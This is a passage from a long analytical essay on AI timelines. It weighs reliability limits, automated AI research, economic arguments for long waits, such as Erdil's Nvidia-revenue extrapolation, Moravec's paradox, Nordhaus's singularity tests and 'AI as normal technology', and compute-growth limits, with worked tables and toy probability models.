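LeCun has also argued that a system that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong on long tasks, because every step carries some chance of a fatal error. Ord's model of METR's time horizons rests on the same assumption. But an agent that catches its errors by running tests can recover from many of them, and agents could not have reached week-long tasks without getting much better at this. The argument is stronger where no test exists, as in much of the company work on which agents still fail.

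*Humanity's First Exam* found a milder version of the problem. When Kelly and colleagues required models to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered questions, the average score of the five best fell to 86%. This means a leading model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on about one easy question in seven. People are inconsistent too, but seldom on questions like these.

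Karpathy's estimate of a decade is based partly on this problem. He told Patel that in self-driving, each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before. Tesla added two or three nines in the roughly five years he was there. At that pace, an agent that is right 90% of the time today would reach 99.9% in three to five years. A mistake in code usually does less harm than a mistake on the road, and employers may accept lower reliability. The AI industry is also putting far more money and people into agents than Tesla put into self-driving.

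### Whether AI could find the missing design itself

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on November 13 that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away and possibly only months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He still thinks agents lack basic learning abilities, but he now expects these agents to discover how to build ones that have them.

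AI won a gold medal in a high-school mathematics competition in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that it solved the problem anyway. He thinks AI research is an easier target than mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company only needs a method that works. In his view, trying thousands of combinations of known ideas would be a good way to improve a model, even if it would be a poor way to do mathematics. Douglas has told him that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since researchers had already found that attention, the mechanism for looking back at earlier text, helped with long sequences.

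A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in choosing what to measure. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters a new game. He also described his study with the Princeton student Jerry Han, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

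These measures suit some of the missing abilities better than others. An agent can test a new way of learning games overnight, but testing whether an agent has become a better employee after six months takes six months, unless a simulated job is a fair substitute. Even an agent that learns quickly needs experience to learn from, and AI companies have no records of most of what people do at work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* acknowledges that missing data would slow an AI-driven burst of research but argues that it wouldn't stop one.

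Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave very different forecasts in a November debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo expects agents' need for large amounts of data to "melt away" fairly soon after AI takes over AI research. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over that research in 2027. Erdil doubts that AI research can keep speeding itself up for long on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass human experts through such a loop before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040. The two largely agree about what today's agents can't do. Their dates differ because Kokotajlo thinks automated research would overcome those limits within months.

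### How missing breakthroughs become years

People who say that agents need a breakthrough seldom say how long it will take. A simple calculation can illustrate what the claim could mean, but it is not a forecast, because nobody knows how many discoveries are missing.

If each discovery takes eight years on average and has a constant hazard rate, the chance of having it after t years is 1 − e^(−t/8), which reaches 50% after 5.5 years. If agents need three discoveries and researchers work on all of them at once, the chance of having all three is that expression cubed, which reaches 50% after 12.6 years. If each discovery has to wait for the one before, the median is about 21 years. If AI assistance doubles the speed of research from today, all of these times halve.

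| Discoveries needed | Median wait | Median date | Chance within four years | Median date with waits halved | Chance within four years with waits halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.5 years | Mid-2032 | 39% | Autumn 2029 | 63% |
| Three at once | 12.6 years | Mid-2039 | 6% | Spring 2033 | 25% |
| Three in sequence | 21.4 years | Spring 2048 | 1% | Summer 2037 | 8% |

Some of these people have given forecasts in the range of eight years. In mid-2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by 2032, which implies a median wait of about seven years. If the chance is the same every year, the average wait would be ten years. In 2024, Sutton gave a 25% chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030, which under the same assumption would put the median around 2038.

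The number of discoveries needed matters even more than the average wait for each, and the six missing abilities might require fewer than six discoveries. Patel thinks continual learning and learning from few examples are closely connected, because an agent on the job never gets much data. One idea might provide both, along with lasting memory. The physical world might still require a separate idea, but only if the milestone includes physical work.

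Halving the waits is also a cautious estimate of AI's help if that help keeps growing. Suppose research runs at its old speed today and the speed doubles every two years. The three medians become 3.1, 4.9 and 6.1 years, so even three discoveries in sequence would probably arrive by early 2033. Because the speed keeps rising, the longest waits shrink the most. Someone who expects AI to accelerate its own development can accept most of the list of missing abilities and still forecast an early date, as Patel now does.

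Turning a discovery into a working agent also takes time. Patel pointed out in 2025 that the training method behind reasoning models seems simple in hindsight, yet companies took about a year and a half after GPT-4 to release one. All the dates in the table should be later by at least a similar delay, unless AI speeds up the engineering too.

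## Economic arguments for decades or a century

Even if researchers give agents every ability they now lack, automation could take decades. Agents need chips to run on, AI research needs chips for experiments, and employers need time to reorganize their work. Some of the latest predicted dates come from arguments about these limits, but many of these arguments are about when AI will change the economy, which may be long after an agent can do a skilled person's job.

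Erdil (2025) made the most detailed case for a long wait in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, written while he worked at Epoch AI. He put the median date for full automation of remote work at around 2045 and the chance of it happening within ten years at 30%.

### Which trend to extend

Erdil thought that people who expected automation within a few years were extrapolating from a vague impression of AI's intelligence. No benchmark showed how much remote work AI could take over, and the share of US income that goes to workers was changing so slowly that extrapolating from it would put automation a century or more away. He preferred to extrapolate from the revenue of Nvidia, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to both AI companies and large technology firms.

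Erdil first estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so he multiplied by four to get roughly $30 trillion, then lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, in 2032 or 2033.

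He expected growth to slow well before then. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter. He also pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate fell by about 30% with each doubling.

So far the slowdown hasn't come. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier. That is $463 billion a year, and the increase works out at about $58 billion of annualized revenue per quarter, nearly three times the old pace. Revenue now has to double 5.4 more times to reach $20 trillion. The date depends on how quickly growth slows from its current rate of one doubling a year:

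| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | Spring 2032 |
| 10% | Early 2034 |
| 20% | 2037 |
| 30% | 2043 |
| 50% (a straight line) | 2087 |

Erdil acknowledged that the 30% figure affects the date, but argued that allowing for any slowdown would still give a wait of several decades. The table doesn't support that, since a mild slowdown adds only two years to the exponential forecast.

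The threshold is doubtful too, because it assumes that companies will spend as much on chips as they now spend on wages. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the cost, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and Nvidia's revenue could reach it around the end of 2028. But Nvidia's customers spend on AI partly in the hope of later profits, so its revenue could pass $2 trillion without agents doing anyone's whole job. Although revenue is a good check on whether the AI industry is slowing down, it doesn't reliably indicate when AI will automate remote work.

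Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) have since measured a trend closer to actual work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, they had workers judge how well AI did thousands of tasks from their own kinds of job. On text-based tasks that take a person about 90 minutes, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in summer 2025. The researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. If the odds of success on the 90-minute tasks kept growing as they did between spring 2024 and summer 2025, AI would reach 99% on them around 2036.

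That is earlier than Erdil's date, but the standard was only "minimally sufficient" quality, and a job is more than a series of separate text tasks. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) also criticizes using benchmarks to predict when AI will take over jobs, even OpenAI's GDPval, which has realistic tasks that hundreds of experts helped build.

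### Research needs chips as well as ideas

Extrapolating exponential revenue growth gives a date in the early 2030s, so a date in the next few years requires faster progress. The AI Futures Project expects this speedup to come from AI doing AI research. Erdil doubted that software alone could produce it. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled.

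His main reason was that AI research needs computation for experiments as well as people to think of them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, the inputs are poor substitutes. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the production function is

research progress = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

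L is research labor and C is computation for experiments, both measured relative to today. Suppose AI multiplies research labor by ten while computation stays the same. Progress becomes 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.8 times as fast. A hundred times as much labor makes it 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of labor can make it more than twice as fast. The square-root rule that Cotra used for Anthropic corresponds to an elasticity of 1 and has no such ceiling:

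| Research labor | Computation | Progress if elasticity is 0.5 | Progress if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 18 | 32 |

Erdil conceded that nobody knew how far labor could replace computation, and called his own arguments "not very strong". METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that software is already improving more than twice as fast as before. That would exceed the ceiling in this example unless the company also ran more experiments, as Tadepalli argues.

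In the formula, better researchers also count only as more researchers. An AI that chose experiments four times as well as people do would get four times as much from the same chips, and the ceiling in the example would rise from 2 to 8. The AI Futures Model includes research taste for this reason, and much of the disagreement is about how far taste can improve. Erdil's best reply is that many important software innovations work only at large scale. If researchers can't find them through small experiments, even excellent researchers have to wait for large ones.

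Erdil also thought that a researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. He expected explosive growth to begin after AI had automated much of the economy, when the extra output could pay for more chips and wider use of AI would supply more data.

Erdil has since moved toward earlier dates. His November 2026 median is 2040, about five years earlier than his 2025 median. He now gives a 20% chance of a research loop before 2029, about two years away, where he earlier gave 10% over ten years. The two estimates don't cover quite the same event, but the change is large, and his view of the loop seems to have moved further than his median date.

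### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at checkers, but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because evolution had spent about a billion years refining perception and movement, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, used this observation to predict that a skill will be hard to automate if it is ancient and if doing it better has long helped animals survive and reproduce. How much people differ in a skill is a clue to how far evolution has refined it. The best mathematicians are far more productive than typical ones, which suggests that natural selection has done little to optimize mathematical ability. People differ much less in skills that evolution has refined, so they mistake those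 skills for easy ones.

On this basis, Erdil expected AI to take over software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, novel writing and some of the work of senior managers relatively early. He expected it to take over the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics later, because those jobs need dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he didn't count them among the hard cases because their jobs need little dexterity.

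He has been right about mathematics and software. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem and writes most of Google's new code, while robots still struggle with open-ended physical work.

In 2025 he also used the paradox to argue that agents would be expensive to run. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but agents were less than ten times faster at the online research they could then do. AI's speed advantage should keep shrinking as it takes on skills that the brain performs more efficiently. Automating all remote work might therefore take at least as much computation as the brains of today's remote workers perform.

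Erdil took the combined computation of all human brains as a rough target. Eight billion brains, at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each, perform 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a second. All of Nvidia's data-center chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹, as much as four million brains. If chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP a second by 2045.

That is more than ten times the target, so on these figures the crossing should come before 2045. The target is also too high, because most people don't do remote work. And the calculation is for running agents in every remote job at once, but an agent able to do any one of those jobs could exist years earlier. That would be enough for TED-AI, which has to cover only a tenth of them at a time.

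Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects the paradox itself in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, so they work on the remaining tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning suddenly improved it around 2012. Sight evolved long before language, yet that breakthrough came years before fluent chatbots.

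Narayanan suspects that whether a computer can check the answer may matter more than the age of the skill. Mathematics and coding can't settle this, because they are both recent and easy to check. Management and choosing which research to pursue are better tests, because they are recent but hard to check. AI should learn them fairly early if Erdil is right, although he warned that a shortage of data would hold back management, and late if Narayanan is right. So far, agents' failures at designing evaluations and writing research papers favor Narayanan. His rule is also more useful for forecasting the automation of AI research, because it identifies which parts of the job are likely to be automated last.

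### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of AI in economic statistics and asked whether the US economy was heading toward a singularity. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

His answer, like Erdil's, depends on an elasticity of substitution. His two inputs are information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else that production needs, above all labor. If the elasticity is above 1, companies can keep replacing labor as information capital improves. Machines then produce more machines, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, labor remains the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth.

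Even in the favorable case, growth can take a long time to accelerate. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year. Growth stayed fairly ordinary at first and took off only after about 70 years. Wages also took off, although workers' share of total income fell toward zero.

He then listed six things that should be visible in the data if a singularity were approaching:

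| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor | Ambiguous, with an elasticity close to 1 | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s | – |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes | About a century |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | – |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | More than a century |
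| Poor measurement is hiding rapid productivity growth | No sign of it outside information technology | – |

The estimate of a century comes from projecting the two positive results forward. In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year once capital received about 80% of income. Capital's actual share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100. If information capital continued on its trend since 1960, it wouldn't dominate the capital stock within a century.

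Nordhaus also checked whether consumers might produce rapid growth by spending a growing share of their money on the products that improve fastest. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, they tended to shift their spending toward products that improve more slowly, which lowered growth by only about 0.1% a year.

The newest figures are similar. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the past two years. That rate would have to be about nine and a half times as high to reach 20%. The third test still points toward a singularity. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But income can shift away from workers for reasons unrelated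 to AI, and Nordhaus noted that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the earlier rise in capital's share.

Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year, yet productivity growth is ordinary. By Erdil's figures, Nvidia's annualized revenue is about 0.4% of a world economy worth about $107 trillion, so doubling it barely affects the total. After five more doublings it would be about 14% of today's world economy, and the effect would be obvious. Productivity growth of 2.1% shows that AI hasn't transformed the economy yet, but the figure could be much the same a few years before such a transformation.

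The tests are also very weak evidence about when capable agents will arrive. Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, notes that innovation never speeds up in Nordhaus's model. Capital improves at a constant 10% a year, and growth accelerates only because the amount of capital keeps rising. The model therefore leaves out AI that does AI research, the mechanism behind most early forecasts. The trends Nordhaus extended also end around 2015, before the first large language models. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the version he published in 2021, reaches the same conclusion, that no singularity is near before 2100. This is a reasonable estimate of where the economy was heading without capable agents.

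### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They expect AI's effects to be equally large but to take decades.

In their framework, a technology passes through several stages, each at its own speed. Narayanan (2026) illustrates them with software in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference. Language models are the invention, and they are improving quickly. Coding agents are products that make the models useful. Early adopters then work out how to use these products well. Finally, whole organizations change to take advantage of them. For example, companies might stop buying standard software and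 have agents write their own. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

The model for this is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all its machines through gears and belts. Owners who merely replaced the engine with an electric generator gained little. The large gains took 40 years. They came when owners used electricity's ability to deliver power anywhere to rearrange the factory around an assembly line, and changed how they trained and hired workers.

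Statistics on use fit the early part of this pattern. Narayanan's World Bank slides cite an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The number of human translators has also stayed roughly stable, even though machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago. In software, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If agents did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

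Some of the delay comes from agents' unreliability. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy had risen dramatically, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an employer can use an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks by giving it only those tasks. An agent that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task is much harder to use, even though it gets the same benchmark score.

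### What slow adoption implies about capability

Very little of this argument concerns when agents could do a skilled person's work. Narayanan accepts that AGI may already exist, in the sense that today's models could transform the economy if organizations adapted to them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers not to adopt their view merely because GPT-5 disappointed them. A forecast of AGI in 2030 is compatible with a forecast that work will take until the 2040s to change.

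They also hold a separate view about capability, which has less historical evidence behind it. In July, Narayanan thought AI had "a very long way to go" before it resembled human intelligence, mainly because it lacked creativity, which nobody knew how to test for. He saw no sign of AI making the surprising connections between fields that people associate with great discoveries. The proofs AI has produced since then count somewhat against this view, but mathematics is easy to check, and he had expected AI to keep improving at such work.

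The comparison with electricity also becomes weaker as agents improve. A generator couldn't rearrange a factory or learn its procedures, so people had to do both. An agent that could do a whole job as well as a skilled person would fit into an existing company much as a new employee does. The company might gain more by reorganizing, but it wouldn't have to do so first. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that gradual early effects don't show that later ones will be gradual. Laws, liability and customers' preferences would still slow adoption, but part of the 40-year delay would disappear.

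So far the predictions about the economy have held up well. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and pay and employment were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Narayanan still describes the change as a matter of decades, but says the framework applies "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself.

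That condition matters because an AI company doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt its agents. OpenAI's own use of agents grew severalfold within months in 2026, rather than over 40 years. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) relies instead on the limits of AI research itself. If some parts of the work are hard to automate, speeding up the others even a hundredfold makes little difference overall.

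Narayanan also expects limits outside the laboratory to remain even if AI improves itself. Medical treatments need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, and better software can't make patients respond sooner. A Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 and most jobs could still be largely unchanged in 2030. These arguments matter a good deal for predicting when a particular profession will change, but they are a weak reason to change the forecast date for the Automated Coder.

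## What happens if progress slows after 2030

Forecasts tend to put the most likely arrival of capable agents between 2027 and 2035, with a declining probability for later years that can extend past 2100. The most likely dates are this early largely because AI companies are increasing their spending and computation at rates they can't sustain for another decade. If agents don't match skilled people while this growth lasts, each later year will probably bring less progress than the years before it.

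### How long the inputs can keep growing

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling each year, it would pass 1% of the world's 2025 economic output (about $117 trillion) around the start of 2029, 10% in late summer 2030 and 100% in spring 2032. So the growth has to slow within about four years, whatever happens to the technology.

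Investors may lose patience sooner. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, almost unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Four of its computing contracts commit it to pay about $710 billion over several years, 14 times its annual revenue. OpenAI didn't confirm the revenue figure and said its business sales had doubled in the third quarter. Two months is a short period to judge by, but spending can't keep tripling every year for long if revenue doesn't grow.

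Chip production shows no sign of slowing yet. The world's AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, and its capacity for running agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, rose 4.6-fold. Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. A single company can also increase its computation faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A company that began with 12.5% and quadrupled its computation every year, while the supply grew 2.6-fold, would need half of the world's supply after a little over three years. If several companies tried this at once, they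 would reach the limit of the supply sooner.

Electricity sets a looser limit. Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20 million would need up to 14 gigawatts for the chips alone, or about 0.4% of the world's average generation of 3,500 gigawatts. If computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year and chips never became more efficient, AI chips would need all the electricity the world now generates by late 2031. If computation per watt doubled every two years, that would happen around the start of 2035. These dates are outer bounds, since power stations and grid connections take years to build and other users won't give up their electricity.

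The supply of researchers grows far more slowly. In Davidson's 2021 report, the number of AI papers rises by about 11% a year, so it takes more than six years to double. One company can hire much faster by recruiting from its rivals or from other fields, but the whole industry can't do so indefinitely. Agents that do research would remove this limit, which is why the early forecasts rely on them so heavily.

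### How a slowdown would delay longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in computation would do to METR's trend. In their model, an agent's time horizon depends on its effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency, A, improves through experiments:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the computation spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. After a while, A settles into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A company that expands its training and its experiments at half the old rate therefore also improves its algorithms at half the old rate, and so

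future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

They applied this to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which computation keeps growing at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they would reach it seven years later than the old trend implies. This delay is longer because they have further to go when the slowdown begins.

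The evidence for the model is modest and comes from two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Their horizons rose with training computation along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, though the line flattened a little for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat two families as decisive. The model also leaves out research labor, human or AI, so it rules out a software-only singularity by assumption.

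Events in 2026 fit the model poorly. Up to 2025, OpenAI's computation and its agents' horizons had grown at almost the same rate, with horizons doubling every seven months. Horizons have since doubled about every four months, which is eightfold a year, and computation would have had to grow as fast to keep pace. Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic grew only three- or fourfold, so computation per dollar would have had to double or triple each year, much faster than chips usually get cheaper. Part of the gain therefore came from something else, probably reinforcement learning.

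A faster trend also makes a later slowdown less important. The next table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 3-hour horizon at 80% success in April 2026 and shows what happens if the doubling time doubles at the start of 2030. Two rows include the 33-fold gap that Naam found between METR's tasks and work at OpenAI.

| Agents reach a working year at 80% success | Constant pace | Half the pace from 2030 |
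|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, doubling every four months | May 2029 | May 2029 |
| METR's tasks, doubling every seven months | October 2031 | July 2033 |
| Company work, doubling every four months | February 2031 | March 2032 |
| Company work, doubling every seven months | September 2034 | Mid-2039 |

The slowdown causes no delay in the first row and a delay of almost five years in the last. People who already expect a late date should therefore worry most about limits on computation, and their forecasts should have the longest tails.

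### Whether better algorithms can take over

The usual reply is that AI companies don't need ever larger training runs, because they keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the training computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that total includes reinforcement learning, though a reader there noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

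Kaplan also compared models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token before any reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
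| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3 the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed, so the improvement came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. It still took computation, because reinforcement learning uses a great deal of it. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, his colleague McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't grow much.

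Pretraining has sped up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since then. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving long-standing mathematical problems, and he expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one. But according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation. The acceleration is therefore a poor example of what algorithms could do if computation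 stopped growing.

From 2020 to 2025, effective compute rose about 10.7-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of about three. If computation stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips, effective compute would grow 46% as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Frontier developers have improved efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while developers of small models have gained much less from the same years of research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the speed of algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, and it states that its method assumes gains of the same size at every scale. Small experiments may also miss improvements that depend on scale, as Erdil argued.

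*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case, which can be written as

capability = T × min(A, T)

T is training computation and A is the quality of the algorithms. If both are 10, capability is 100. If automated research raises A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, capability is still 100, because the company has no training run large enough to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 would raise capability to 400. The same paper gives a reason not to take this case too literally. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large scales because they expected more computation every year. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the scale they have.

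Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale matters but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. Comparing old and new methods across that whole range would credit the algorithm with a gain that came largely from using more computation. But Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months. If a company's computation rises by half between measurements, and the method's advantage grows steadily with each tenfold increase in scale, scale inflates the measured gain by only about 5%. Most of the measured progress would then continue on fixed hardware. He concedes that this depends on how companies measure progress in practice, and asks them to publish the data.

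Davidson's answer addresses the risk of overestimating past progress better than it addresses the difficulty of finding new methods, because a company with a fixed number of chips can't run more experiments each year. It seems reasonable to expect that with better algorithms alone, progress would continue at somewhat less than half its old pace at first, then slow further as the easy improvements run out, unless agents become much better than people at choosing experiments.

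### How a near peak can have a distant tail

A simple forecast with two rates shows what such a slowdown does to the dates. Suppose an agent that can do a skilled person's whole job has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2035, if it hasn't arrived before, and a 1% chance in each year after that. The chance that it hasn't arrived is 0.9⁶, or 53%, at the end of 2032 and 0.9⁷, or 48%, a year later, so the median is 2033. At the end of 2035 it is 0.9⁹, or 39%. Another 65 years at 1% leave

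0.9⁹ × 0.99⁶⁵ = 0.39 × 0.52 = 0.20

or a 20% chance that the agent arrives after 2100. Changing the later rate leaves the median at 2033 but transforms the tail:

| Yearly chance after 2035 | Chance of arrival after 2050 | Chance of arrival after 2100 | 90% chance of arrival by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36% | 28% | 2306 |
| 1% | 33% | 20% | 2170 |
| 2% | 29% | 10% | 2103 |
| 5% | 18% | 1% | 2062 |
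| 10% | 8% | Less than 0.1% | 2048 |

Two people can therefore agree on a median of 2033 and still disagree widely about 2100. The early rate matters more for the median, and a fairly small disagreement about the next nine years can move it by decades. If the chance is 5% a year until 2035 instead of 10%, and 1% a year after that, the median moves from 2033 to about 2059, because the event will then probably not happen during the period of fast growth.

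If the milestone is equally likely to lie at any level of effective compute within a wide range, the yearly chance of reaching it falls in proportion to the pace of progress. If a freeze in computation cut progress to 46% of its earlier pace, a 10% yearly chance would fall to 4.6%. If a lack of experiments also made algorithms improve only half as fast, it would fall to 2.3%. A forecaster needs another reason to go as low as 1%. One is that nine years of enormous investment without success would suggest that agents lack something that more computation and better versions of current methods don't supply. A chance of 1% a year is at the top of the range that Davidson's historical cases suggested for the first year of an ambitious research project, which was 0.1% to 1%.

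Ord makes a more general case for long tails in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In early 2026 his median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. Those figures imply an average yearly chance of about 3.5% until 2029, 6% from then to 2038 and just under 2% afterwards. If the last rate stayed constant, the chance of arrival after 2100 would be about 16%. Ord's forecast has nearly the same tail as the two-rate forecast, although he is much less confident about the next few years.

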